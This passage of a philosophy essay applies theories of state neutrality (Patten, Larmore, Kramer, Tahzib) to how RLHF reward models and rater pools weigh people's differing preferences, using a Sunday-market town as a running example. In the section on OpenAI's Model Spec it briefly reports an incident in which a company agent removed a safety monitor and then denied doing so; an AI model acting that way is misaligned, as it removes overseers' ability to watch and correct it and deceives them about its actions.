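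A lottery gives A and B the same expected satisfaction as the blend does, but after the draw one of them has nothing. Over many small decisions the wins and losses should roughly even out, but the loser of a single irreversible decision gets nothing beyond having had a chance. This lottery favors B compared with majority choice, though some lotteries don't. Halpern and colleagues discuss the maximal lottery, which is certain to select an option that beats every other option by majority. With only x and y to choose from, it therefore gives the same result as majority choice.

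Refusing to answer leaves y in place, which favors B because B already has what it wants. An aggregator that gave no answer on the Sunday market would leave the town without one, as the 15 religious objectors wish. Whether refusing is the cautious choice depends on what people do when the aggregator gives no answer.

Leaving out people who gave no data can reverse a result. If half the members of A never answered, the count is 20 for x and 30 for y. The missing members get a weight of 0, as if a filter had dropped them, though nobody wrote a rule about them.

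If 55 percent of people support x, an aggregator that copies existing opinion gives x in 55 percent of its answers. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) calls this aim distributional pluralism and describes it as matching a population's distribution of values. Such an aggregator favors whatever is already popular, including views that owe their popularity to past favoritism. It also balances views only across users, so someone who asks once gets x or y and never sees the distribution.

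### One score for people who disagree

Large language models rely on a less obvious aggregator. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use people's judgments of a model's responses to train it further. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual procedure. A model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The developers collect many such comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a program that gives each response a single score. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior.

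The fitting step normally assumes that the probability of a rater preferring response *a* to response *b* depends only on the difference between their scores *r*:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))).

Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer *a* to *b*. The best fit sets the difference between their scores at ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The difference would be the same if every rater chose *a* 70 percent of the time. Two groups with firm, opposite views therefore produce the same scores as one group with a mild, shared preference, and the fit treats the 30 dissenters as noise.

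Training then magnifies the difference. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each response with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(*βr*), where *β* is larger when the penalty for drifting is weaker. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write *a* or *b*. With *β* = 1, the trained model writes *a* 70 percent of the time, which matches the existing split in opinion. With *β* = 5, it writes *a* about 98.6 percent of the time, which is close to always choosing the majority's response. So the dissenters get the response they prefer either 30 percent of the time or less than 2 percent of the time, depending on a setting whose stated purpose is to control drift.

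A default's effects are harder to foresee when there are more than two candidate responses. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) mention a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. Suppose the candidates are a religious reply, a gentle general reply and a practical one, and 55 of 100 raters rank them in that order. The other 45 rank the general reply first, the practical one second and the religious one last.

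Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the reward model ranks responses by how often each would beat a randomly drawn candidate. This voting rule is called the Borda count. If the three candidates are equally common, and a response drawn against itself counts as half a win, the general reply wins 65 percent of the time, the religious reply 53 percent and the practical one 32 percent. The general reply gets the highest score although 55 raters prefer the religious one. Borda tends to favor answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others dislike, so a group with distinctive tastes may get many bland replies.

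Developers often take a majority vote on each comparison before they fit the reward model. The religious reply then comes first, because it beats each of the others by 55 to 45. It can also come first without any vote if the original model mostly writes general replies. When 90 percent of the candidates are general and 5 percent are of each of the other two kinds, the religious reply wins about 55 percent of the time and the general reply about 52 percent. The raters' preferences are unchanged, but the general reply loses its lead because it now competes mainly with other general replies.

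Mishra (2023) warned in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that developers whose raters have consistent preferences could end up with differently aligned models because they used different voting rules. At the time, companies such as OpenAI did not report which rule they used.

Even "equal weights" is ambiguous, because it can mean equal weight per comparison or per rater. The standard calculation weights each comparison equally, so a rater who supplies 60 comparisons counts four times as much as one who supplies 15. Developers can correct this by dividing each rater's contribution by the number of comparisons they made.

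Designers cannot easily recover information they never collected. As *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out, a comparison does not show how strongly a rater prefers a response or why. It also does not separate what raters want for themselves from what they think would be good for the public. A designer who wanted to apply something like the external-preference filter to such data could not tell which preferences to drop.

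### Whose preferences training loses

Some groups are at a disadvantage before rating begins because few of their members are raters. Mishra reported that Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals made up about half of OpenAI's raters, probably because labor in those countries was cheap. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested a remedy on PRISM, a public dataset with ratings from about 1,500 people in 75 countries. They drew a panel of 145 raters that matched the US adult population on seven traits, including religion, age and education. They trained one set of models on the panel's ratings alone, another on all raters' ratings with weights based on each rater's chance of selection, and a third on all raters' ratings without weights.

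Sana and colleagues judged the models against 75 principles drawn up by a representative American panel. The models trained on the small panel came closest to the principles, and the weighted version beat the unweighted one. So a procedure that ignored about nine raters in ten reflected the views of American adults better than one that used them all. A panel that matched the population of Brazil would have included different people, and there is no reason to expect that models trained on it would have done as well on an American test.

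Whether an unrepresentative pool of raters is a fault depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who stand in for the designers' own judgment, raters who supply evidence the designers lack, and raters who have authority to decide on behalf of a community. Raters who only stand in for the designers can be expected to resemble them, but when raters decide for a community, the people they fail to represent have grounds for complaint.

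Even representative raters can choose only among the responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues commissioned a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, participants chose among several model-generated responses, including two that the researchers had selected because they expressed opposite values. One scale ran from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and another from survival values, meaning a concern with economic and physical security, to self-expression. People in every country varied widely, but the 21 language models' answers in English were almost all secular and self-expressive, and covered only 41 percent of the participants' scores.

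This affects training because developers usually draw the candidate responses from such models. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt, on average only 15 percent of the sets included a traditional response, and 30 percent included one expressing survival values. A rater who preferred traditional responses therefore usually had none to choose. Which raters lose out depends on the language, though, since some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

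The next loss occurs when developers reduce several opinions to one label. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected 27,375 ratings of responses on gender-related topics from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Raters of the same response disagreed in about 85 percent of cases. Men rated responses as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than models trained on men's.

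Ali and colleagues then trained models on the same toxicity ratings, handling the disagreement between raters in five ways. Compared with an untrained model, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, averaging by 0.229, majority vote by 0.158, taking one rater's answer by 0.146, and using only unanimous cases by 0.039. The choice of rule makes a difference, though keeping every rating also leaves more data to learn from, which may explain some of its advantage. Another AI model scored the toxicity, and its scores do not measure whether conservatives or liberals got more of what they wanted.

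In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied which acceptable answers are lost when only one can be chosen. Twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three responses and three raters, who could accept as many responses as they liked. For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so choosing only one would discard an answer that most raters accepted. Their opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, for Malaya, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

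Participants accepted about 65 percent of all the responses. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80 percent of the prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support, which makes the 79 percent less striking. The study does show that picking one winner discards acceptable answers. The 79 percent is not evidence that those answers belonged to particular cultural groups, although the participants' written reasons suggest that some did.

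Gopinadh and colleagues measured losses by group in their simulation of 60 raters, split evenly among the three tastes for length and style. A single reward model agreed with the best-served group in 56 percent of comparisons and with the others in 41 and 40 percent, so its overall agreement was below the 50 percent expected by chance. Training separate reward models for different clusters of raters raised agreement for all three groups. It also narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest figures from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points, though the group that the single model had served best now had the lowest agreement, at 64 percent.

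Gopinadh and colleagues blame the dominance of majorities, but that explanation is odd because their simulation has three equal groups of 20. Group size matters more when the data are unbalanced. *PAFO* (2026) observes that a reward model trained on mixed data tends to learn the majority's preferences, and proposes extra training on a minority's ratings.

Reward models can also fail people because of their dialect. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used software to translate 1,843 test items from mainstream American English into African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and checked how often 17 reward models still picked the response marked as better. Accuracy fell for every model, by 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of them. People who use this dialect get worse service whatever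 their conception of the good is.

All 17 models also scored the mainstream versions higher than the machine translations. When people had written or translated the texts, which version scored higher varied by model, so clumsy machine translation may explain some of the lower scores. The test that found a loss of accuracy also used machine translations, and it would be good to repeat it with texts written or translated by people.

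Equal effort does not guarantee equal results, even when developers train for each group separately. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), researchers gave the same training budget to groups that differed in politics, gender, marital status, education or income. The models got better at matching every group's answers, yet every gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened. The widening was statistically clear for politics, gender and marital status. Democrats started ahead and gained more, roughly doubling the political gap. This training would pass a test of whether any group was harmed but fail a strict test of equal effect.

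A model may keep the ability to express a view that it no longer gives by default. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that when researchers trained models on the majority answers of one group, such as very liberal Democrats or Protestants, the models' default answers collapsed toward that group at rates of 93 percent for politics and 89 percent for religion. The models also became bad at taking another group's perspective on request, succeeding about a third of the time. Further training in recognizing different perspectives raised this to 66 percent for politics and 78 percent for religion, but the defaults barely moved. Users from the other group could then get answers that suited them, but only if they knew to ask for them.

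### Size, direction and avoidability

Even if every default helps some groups more than others, some defaults are far worse for the minority. In the example with 70 raters against 30, the minority gets its preferred response in 30 percent of cases under one setting and in fewer than 2 percent under another. A designer therefore can't show that a filter is as good as the alternatives just by pointing out that they all have unequal effects.

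The direction of an effect also matters, especially when decisions repeat, because a rule can disadvantage the same group every time. Under equal weights, the 15 religious objectors in the Sunday market town will win some votes and lose others. A lottery may likewise go against them one week and favor them the next. Under a filter that always gives their faith's preferences a weight of 0, they can win only when enough other people happen to want the same thing.

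Some inequalities are also easy to remove. Zhang and colleagues asked a single model for four responses that represented diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a response expressing survival values rose from 30 to 53 percent. Training on these more varied candidates also taught models a chosen set of values far more effectively. Once developers know this, they can hardly call the loss of traditional answers an inevitable result of aggregation.

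The choice of method matters even for very small groups. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) compares an older and a newer way of protecting a minority in a task based on film reviews. As the minority shrank from 20 percent of the data to 1 percent, its score fell by about 12 percent under the older method and by under 6 percent under the newer one. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a larger change. Instead of aggregating everyone's preferences into one target, they would build many AI systems, each following norms that the people concerned had agreed on for its role. Each default would then affect fewer people, though each system would still need a default for questions its norms left open.

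In the town, a Saturday market might suit the 45 buyers and sellers as well as a Sunday one. If it did, and if the residents who want quiet only care about Sundays, a filter that forces through the Sunday market would impose an avoidable loss on those residents. If Saturday is impossible, the town has to disappoint somebody, so an objection to the filter needs some basis other than that disappointment.

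Leaving out a filter has effects of its own, and not only in disputes about religion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the raters who gave the most inconsistent answers reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. Inconsistency leaned in particular directions in their data, so even a filter as seemingly innocent as dropping careless answers changes which views prevail. Keeping the inconsistent raters lets their answers decide those same prompts. A developer who knows this and leaves the data alone has chosen between two sets of verdicts, and owes the people affected a reason just as much as a developer who filters.

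## Neutrality of aim

In the Sunday market vote, the decline filter and the external-preference filter drop the same 15 preferences, so a test of effects on that vote cannot distinguish them. Neutrality of aim depends instead on what the designers were trying to achieve. As Patten defines it, a state violates neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy to make a particular conception of the good more or less successful. The tax reform that empties the monasteries violates it only if the state adopted the reform to reduce the number of monks.

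### Aims and reasons

An aim is what someone tries to bring about, and a justification is their reason for trying. The designer of the decline filter aims to shrink a faith, and his justification is that a town with fewer faiths is cheaper to run. He would do the same to a faith he admired if it cost the town as much. He therefore violates neutrality of aim without judging the faith's worth.

He is aiming at the faith's decline, even if he says it is only a means to a cheaper town. If the faith keeps all its members, the town saves nothing and the filter has failed by his own standard. Someone who needs a thing to happen for his plan to work is aiming at that thing, even if he wants it for the sake of something else.

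The worth filter is the reverse case. Its designer judges the faith worthless and concludes that the town should ignore it when deciding about shops. That plan would not change if the faith doubled in size.

Writers often confuse neutrality of aim with neutrality of justification because the word "reason" covers both. For Tahzib, neutrality of aim concerns motivating reasons, which actually moved someone to act, while neutrality of justification concerns normative reasons, which count in favor of the act. Grill (2012), in *Neutrality as a Constraint on Political Reasoning*, complains that phrases such as "on the basis of" blur this distinction. Reiff (2022), in *Neutrality and Excellence*, treats Rawls's "neutrality of aim" as another name for neutrality of justification, so the phrase has a different meaning in Reiff than in Patten.

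### Whether a state or a company can have an aim

An engineer who writes a filter alone has aims, but some critics doubt that a state can have intentions, and their doubt would apply equally to a company. George Sher, a critic of neutrality, makes a more practical objection in *Beyond Neutrality* (1997). In a passage that Grill quotes, he points out that many people act together to put most laws into effect, and that most of them have several reasons for acting. He concludes that if legitimacy depended on motives, people could seldom find out whether a law was legitimate. He later adds that legislators are not always candid and often do not understand their own reasons.

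Suppose a town council of nine needs five votes to adopt a filter. Four members vote for it to stop quarrels, three vote for it because they want the faith to shrink, and two vote against it. Most of the filter's supporters wanted peace, but it would have failed without the three who wanted the faith to shrink, so we cannot determine the council's aim by counting motives.

The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer, who defends neutrality of aim in *Liberalism with Excellence* (2017), replies that attributing an intention to a law is "not an exercise in mind-reading." According to Tahzib, Kramer thinks we should ask which objectives best explain why officials adopted the law and kept it. The evidence is the wording of the law, the public statements of the officials responsible for it, and the social context of those statements. Lawyers already interpret statutes this way.

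A wish for peace would explain the council's filter well if the filter applied only to the subjects that caused quarrels and expired after a quiet year, but badly if it were permanent and also covered street lighting. Some cases will remain unclear, because an interpreter has to judge whether officials were sincere and which of several objectives was the main one. Kramer accepts that some laws may not support attributing any aim at all.

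Courts attribute intentions to public bodies despite these difficulties. Corbin (2015), in *Intentional Discrimination in Establishment Clause Jurisprudence*, discusses *Town of Greece v. Galloway*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld a town's practice of legislative prayer although the prayers were overwhelmingly Christian. The Court ruled this way partly because it concluded that the town had not intentionally excluded other religions. The case shows that a ruling can depend on intentions, though not that judges identify them correctly.

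### Old laws and second votes

Sher also asks why an aim should matter to a law's legitimacy. Many laws are old, and he finds it strange that their standing should depend on the "mental processes of long-dead persons." He adds that a legislature could make a non-neutral law neutral by repealing it and passing it again with neutral motives. Suppose the council learns that its predecessors adopted a filter to shrink the faith. It repeals the filter and passes the same text the next day, this time only for the sake of peace. If neutrality depends on legislators' motives, the filter is now neutral, although nothing has changed for the 15 believers. In Grill's view, the difficulty of discovering motives makes the test useless in practice, but this objection is more damaging because it shows that the test is morally arbitrary.

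Kramer's account can handle both cases. Under it, officials' reasons for keeping a law count as well as their reasons for adopting it. A law that closes shops on Sundays may have begun as an attempt to fill the churches and survived because shop workers like having the same day off, so the intention we attribute to it can change. In Tuesday's vote, by contrast, the wording, the people affected and the town's recent history are the same as on Monday, so an interpreter who ignores private thoughts has no grounds for attributing a new objective.

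Grill also applies the objection to Sher's own view. Sher thinks the best version of neutrality ignores motives and requires that the person considering a policy can find a neutral argument for it that seems plausible and reasonably strong. But legislators could meet that test too by repealing a law, considering different arguments and enacting it again. Grill's solution is to make neutrality independent of how arguments seem to the legislator. A test of aims cannot adopt this solution, because an aim has to be somebody's aim.

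Two towns with identical filters can therefore get different verdicts if one adopted its filter to shrink the faith and the other to keep the peace. This is less odd than Sher suggests. Believers in both towns lose the same votes, but only those in the first can complain that their council is trying to get rid of their religion. Those in the second may have other complaints.

### School prayer as a means to peace

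Suppose a state requires pupils to recite prayers because officials expect this to promote social peace. The officials have no view about whether religion is true and do not care whether it gains believers. Kramer holds that the law is still non-neutral in its intention, because an intention covers the means as well as the end. In his view, officials who choose prayer as their means have intentionally favored religious conceptions of the good over non-religious ones.

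Tahzib considers two ways to read this argument and rejects both. The first goes like this:

1. The state intends pupils to pray, as a means to peace.
2. The prayers will have the effect of advantaging religion.
3. So the state intends to advantage religion.

The conclusion follows only if people intend every effect of what they intentionally do, and they don't. Tahzib imagines that the prayers bring peace but also put a generation of pupils off religion, so that atheism spreads. The officials may have expected religion to prosper, but none of their intentions has failed. If they had intended religion to prosper, that intention would have failed.

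On the second reading, requiring the prayers is itself a way of favoring religion rather than a cause of it, so officials cannot intend to require them without intending to favor religion. Tahzib replies that someone who intends to thank three people need not intend to thank a prime number of people, even though thanking three people logically entails it. A person can intend an act under one true description without intending it under another.

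Tahzib's first reply seems right, but the second is less convincing. Nobody in his example cares whether three is prime, and the person giving thanks may never have thought about it. But officials who make prayer compulsory know that they are treating religion and irreligion differently. Philosophers call this the closeness problem, and a standard example concerns cavers whose companion is stuck in the only exit. If they blow him up, they can hardly say that they intended to clear the exit but not to kill him. Tahzib could answer that the cavers did wrong, but that their intention doesn't explain why it was wrong. He takes the same view of school prayer, agreeing that the policy is not neutral and denying only that the officials' intention makes it so.

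The designer of the peace filter intends the town to stop counting the faith's objections in order to stop quarrels. On Kramer's view, she has intentionally placed one conception of the good below the others, so her filter fails the test of neutral aim. On Tahzib's view, we should ask what would make her plan fail. Suppose the believers take offense, recruit harder and double their numbers, but the quarrels stop. Her plan has then succeeded completely, which would be impossible if she had aimed at the faith's decline.

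The answer also depends on what it means for a conception of the good to succeed. If success means having many members or being easy to practice in private, losing votes can at most cause a loss of success, so Kramer would need the first argument, which fails. But Raz's wider version of success includes the ability to promote an ideal in one's society. On that version, having less influence over the town's decisions is part of being less successful, so the second argument applies. The designer would have to say that she intended to give the 15 no say but did not intend to give them less say than their neighbors, which is hard to believe and closer to the cavers' excuse than to the prime number.

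A wish for peace can also lead to much worse policies. Reiff repeats Kramer's warning that a government might try to maintain civil order by segregating or expelling a minority whose presence provokes violence. Officials could do this without caring whether the minority's way of life succeeds. The peace filter is far milder, but it matters who starts the quarrels. If the 15 shout down their opponents at meetings, the council could make a rule against shouting. If other residents cause trouble whenever the faith gets its way, the filter rewards them for it.

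### Evidence of a filter's aim

Kramer's method requires evidence that other people can inspect, and one place to start is the wording of the filter's rule. A rule that names a faith is more suspect than one that covers a class of preferences. But a designer who knows the town can choose a general rule because it will affect only one group, so general wording does not prove an innocent aim.

Developers' public statements are another source. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI developers around the world have begun to publish documents describing how they intend their models to behave. These documents resemble the official statements that Kramer would consult and have the same weakness, because developers write them knowing that the public will read them.

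The instructions a company gives its raters are closer to the training itself. A company might tell raters to mark down any answer that mentions prayer favorably, or to mark down answers that press a way of life on users who did not ask for advice. The first instruction is aimed at religion, while the second would also apply to a chatbot that lectured believers about atheism.

Internal records can show what the designers measured. This is particularly good evidence of their aim, because it shows which result would have led them to call the filter a failure. The designer of the decline filter would count the faith's members, and the designer of the peace filter would count quarrels.

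Rules that designers tried and then dropped can also reveal their aim. In one version of the Sunday market case, 10 of the market's supporters want it only because they think the devout should get used to modern life. Suppose a designer applies the external-preference filter, sees the market lose by 35 to 40, and then switches to a rule that names the faith, under which the market wins by 45 to 40. The designer can hardly claim that the aim was to avoid counting anyone twice. The switch may show hostility to the faith or just a strong wish for a market, and an investigator would need other records to tell which.

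### What OpenAI's Model Spec settles

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organized around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should still approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because they seem to want to hear it.

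If OpenAI means what it says, this default counts against the idea that it aims to make some conceptions of the good more successful than others. The default also gives critics a standard for judging OpenAI's models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an earlier OpenAI post, explains that a public target helps people tell whether a behavior is a bug or a feature. If a model's answers leaned toward secular views when users had not asked for them, as those of many earlier models did, critics could use OpenAI's own document to call this a fault.

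The Spec leaves much unspecified, including how OpenAI produces the behavior it wants. The company calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says that it does not describe all of its training or every internal policy. The Spec also covers only the model, not the entire product. If a developer filtered people's survey answers before they reached a model, a document like this might not mention the filter.

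Nor does a stated aim show what a model has learned. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models do not fully match the Spec:

- Training can lag behind the text, which usually describes behavior up to three months ahead.
- Training can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with the Spec.
- No training process can cover every situation.
- A model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in new situations.

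When developers train behavior into a model instead of writing it line by line, the behavior alone is weak evidence of what they were aiming at. For example, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports an incident that OpenAI had disclosed a week before the update, in which an agent belonging to the company removed a safety monitor and afterwards denied it. The agent's conduct was the opposite of honest and transparent, but it would be rash to infer from it that OpenAI wanted its agents to lie.

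A filter can exist without anyone intending it. Suppose training leads a model to give less weight to what religious users want, but nobody at the company intended this or knows about it. The company has not violated neutrality of aim. Learned behavior therefore passes this test very easily, however lopsided the results.

Kramer's question about why people keep a rule makes the test somewhat harder to pass. Once a company has measured such a tilt, leaving it in place is a decision, and if the tilt would be easy to fix, outsiders have some reason to suspect that it serves a purpose. But a company may expect an effect without intending it, for example when it leaves a known fault alone because it has worse ones to fix.

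The Spec's revision history shows what OpenAI changed but cannot settle why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version with the previous one and found that OpenAI had cut back its guidance on loving humanity and being curious, each of which used to have its own section. OpenAI described the change as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. OpenAI says that dozens of its staff have written parts of the Spec and many more have commented on it, so there may be no single reason for the cuts, as Sher would expect.

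### The four filters

The decline filter fails the test of aim because it is meant to shrink a faith, and it would fail even if the faith never lost a member. The peace filter fails if Kramer is right about means and passes if Tahzib is right.

The worth filter passes on the literal definition, although its designer despises the faith. Someone who considers a religion worthless will probably not be sorry to see it decline, so an investigator would have good reason to check the records for a hidden aim. But being pleased by the decline is different from trying to cause it. On Kramer's broader view of means, this filter would fail along with the peace filter, since both deliberately single out one faith for exclusion.

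The external-preference filter passes on either view if its designer is truly trying to count each person once. If the designer had instead noticed that only the 15 held external preferences, and chose the rule to weaken their faith, it would be a decline filter that does not mention religion.

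## Neutrality of justification

The designer of the worth filter does not need the faith to shrink, so he passes a literal test of aim. But he ignores its members because he thinks their religion is worthless, and neutrality of justification rules out reasons of that kind. As Patten defines it, a state violates the requirement when its fundamental reason for adopting a policy involves a judgment about the value of a particular conception of the good. The tax reform that empties the monasteries meets the requirement if the treasury adopts it to raise money it needs, but not if the treasury adopts it because officials think monks waste their lives. Favorable judgments count too, so a state would also violate the requirement if it exempted monasteries from tax because it considered prayer the best way to spend a life.

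Most liberals who defend neutrality now defend this version. Tahzib describes it slightly differently, as a ban on basing policy on reasons drawn from a controversial religious or ethical doctrine. The state must use reasons that citizens can share or at least understand, which for Rawls meant common sense, uncontroversial science and political ideas such as freedom and fairness. An official who moves a bridge because an angel told her the river will flood satisfies Patten's definition, since she has not judged anyone's way of life, but she fails Tahzib's, since other citizens cannot check her reason. Patten's narrower definition should be applied to the filters in the Sunday market case because they raise the question of worth.

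### Larmore's argument from respect

Charles Larmore gave this version one of its best-known defenses. Lehning (1990), in *Liberalism and Capabilities*, quotes Larmore's rule from *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987) that a state should not promote a conception of the good "because of its presumed intrinsic superiority." The rule restricts the state's reasons, so a state may repair the road to a Methodist chapel as long as its reason is not that Methodists live better than other people.

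Larmore described neutrality as a constraint on what anyone can invoke to justify a political decision. Grill extends this idea by treating neutrality as a filter that removes non-neutral reasons from political reasoning, whatever process then turns the remaining reasons into a decision. A preference filter does the same to preferences, so testing one for neutrality of justification means filtering the reasons for having it.

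Larmore (1999), in *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism*, explains why a state should accept this constraint. He starts from the claim that reasonable people, meaning those who think and talk in good faith and use the ordinary capacities of reason, tend to disagree about how to live, and disagree more the more they discuss it. Many Europeans came to accept this during a century of religious wars. Someone who rejects our view of the good life therefore need not be stupid or dishonest.

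Disagreement alone does not show that the state should stay out, so the argument also needs a premise about force. Political principles are those we think a state may force people to obey, whereas we may think ingratitude is wrong without thinking that the police should punish it. Larmore accepts that no state could exist without force, but he objects to relying on force alone. A threat works only on someone who can see it as a reason to obey. If officials give a citizen no reason for a rule except the penalty, they use her ability to reason merely as a means of getting her to comply, while the rule depends on their reasoning and not on hers. To respect her as a person, they must be able to justify a coercive principle to her as well as they can to themselves.

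When citizens who accept this disagree, they set aside the disputed beliefs and look for principles in a minimal morality that reasonable people can share. In the Sunday market town, both sides could talk about noise, sleep, wages and public order, but the 15 believers would not argue that God forbids Sunday trade, and the designer of the worth filter would not argue that the believers' faith is superstition.

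Larmore holds that equal respect is citizens' reason for seeking agreement at all, so it does not matter only because they agree on it. Equal respect also limits whose rejection counts, because the test is what people would accept if they were reasonable and committed to equal respect. A resident who thinks his neighbors deserve no respect cannot block a rule by refusing to accept it.

Larmore applies the requirement mainly to constitutional principles, which can leave many decisions to a majority vote. He thinks appeals to controversial ideals may sometimes be appropriate in those votes, so he could let the 15 vote against the market for religious reasons. But a filter is a standing rule about whose wishes count in every vote, which makes it much more like part of a constitution than a decision about a market. On this view, its designer has to meet a stricter standard than the voters do.

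Larmore also wants neutrality to have a neutral justification. According to *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty*, he thinks Mill failed to provide one. Mill's principles treat ways of life neutrally, but he defended them by appealing to the value of individuality, which reasonable people dispute. Equal respect may not do better as a justification. Carroll (2006), in *On Scepticism, Neutrality and the Social Contract*, warns that an argument from any substantive moral value risks begging the question against people who reject that value. Larmore (2005), in *Respect for Persons*, accepts that the idea of equal dignity comes from particular religious and cultural traditions, but holds that it applies to everyone.

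Respect seems to presuppose less than individuality does. A monk who doesn't want to think for himself about how to live can still want an explanation before somebody forces him to do something. But someone who thinks heretics deserve no explanation will reject even this, so the justification is neutral only among people who already accept equal respect.

### Reasons given and reasons available

A policy can have many possible reasons, so anyone applying the test has to decide which ones to examine. Tahzib distinguishes two versions of the test. In the first, stated justification, the evaluator examines the reasons officials gave in public, whether in the text of a law, in debate or in speeches. In the second, available justification, the evaluator checks whether a good neutral reason exists, even if nobody mentioned it.

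The second version needs a standard for what counts as a good justification. Grill sets out three that George Sher considered. If any argument with neutral premises is enough, every policy passes, because somebody can always invent one. For example, the council could claim that ignoring the 15 saves paper. If the argument must contain no errors and give a stronger reason than the arguments for any alternative, a neutral state can adopt only the best possible policies, which is far too strict. Sher's own standard falls between these two. It requires an argument that seems plausible and reasonably strong to whoever is considering the policy.

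The same filter can pass one version of this test and fail the other. Suppose two towns each give one faith's preferences a weight of 0. In Northtown, the council announces that the faith is superstition. But the town's records show that fights broke out after eight of the last ten votes in which the faith's members decided the result, and a six-month trial of the filter stopped the fighting. In Southtown, the council announces that the filter will prevent fights, although nobody there has ever fought over a vote.

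Northtown's filter fails the test of stated justification because the council justified it by judging the faith's worth. It passes the test of available justification if stopping the fights is a strong enough reason to exclude the faith. Southtown's filter passes the test of stated justification but fails the test of available justification, unless there is another good neutral reason for it.

Neither version seems enough by itself. If we judge only stated reasons, we penalize Northtown's council for being candid and give officials everywhere a motive to hide what they think. If we judge only available reasons, we overlook the fact that the council told some residents their religion was worthless and never offered them the reason they might have accepted. Larmore's argument gives some support to both versions. Officials must be able to justify a rule to the people who must obey it, but officials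 who never try have hardly engaged with those people's reason.

An example from Tahzib makes the second version look incomplete. Devout Christian officials pass a set of liberal and fairly egalitarian laws because they believe these laws best express the law of God. A good neutral argument for the same laws exists, so the laws pass a test of available justification. Tahzib also compares two identical sets of just laws. One legislature passes them because voters gave it a mandate, and the other because wealthy donors promised its members rewards. The same reasons are available in both cases, but the laws passed for rewards arguably lack legitimacy.

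Defenders of neutrality also disagree about whether everyone has to accept a law for the same reason. Consensus theorists think so, while convergence theorists allow different citizens to have different reasons. If believers supported a Sunday closing law because of God's command and shop workers supported it because they wanted a common day off, a convergence theorist could count the law as justified to both groups, although only the shop workers' reason is neutral.

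Grill points out a gap in Sher's standard. Suppose a powerful group installs a government to promote a pious way of life, and chooses officials who mistakenly believe that its policies serve only neutral values. The officials can sincerely give neutral arguments that seem good to them, so their policies pass Sher's test. Something similar could happen in Southtown if a software firm that despised the faith sold the council its filter along with a misleading study of public disorder. Grill would require neutrality of anyone who reasons about what the government should do, which would include the firm as well as the council.

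When training produces a filter that nobody intended, no one has stated a reason for it. We can still ask whether the company has a good neutral reason for leaving the model as it is.

### A state religion for the sake of peace

The main objection to neutrality of justification is that too many policies pass. Tahzib illustrates this with Convivia, an imaginary state from Kramer's *Liberalism with Excellence* that makes Buddhism its national religion and gives it special privileges. Officials would clearly violate the requirement if they justified this by saying that Buddhism was true, or better than other religions. Suppose instead they say that the spread of Buddhism will make citizens more peaceful and public-spirited. Suppose also that they are right, and that these benefits are a good enough reason for the policy in Convivia's circumstances. The policy then passes both versions of the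 test, because the stated reason is both neutral and good, even though having an official religion is a very clear case of taking sides.

Patten gives a version with a more familiar motive. His legislators do not know whether the majority religion is true, but they think that associating the state with it will make many citizens see the state as more legitimate. The state will then be more effective in pursuing its other goals. Raz had made a related criticism in 1986. Arneson notes in *Neutrality and Utility* (1990) that his own example, about civil peace, works only if peace is uncontroversially good for everyone in the society. If some citizens think that living at peace with unbelievers is a sin, a state that appeals to peace already takes a side against them.

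Nation-building is a less contrived case. Tahzib mentions official languages, national holidays and streets renamed after national heroes. Governments often adopt these policies for the sake of social cohesion, but the policies promote one national culture.

A defender can reply that real governments are seldom in Convivia's position. Most states could promote peace by less partial means, such as better policing or a secular civic holiday, so the neutral argument for a state religion will usually be weak. Fewer bad policies then pass the test, but the objection stands because the argument is strong in Kramer's case.

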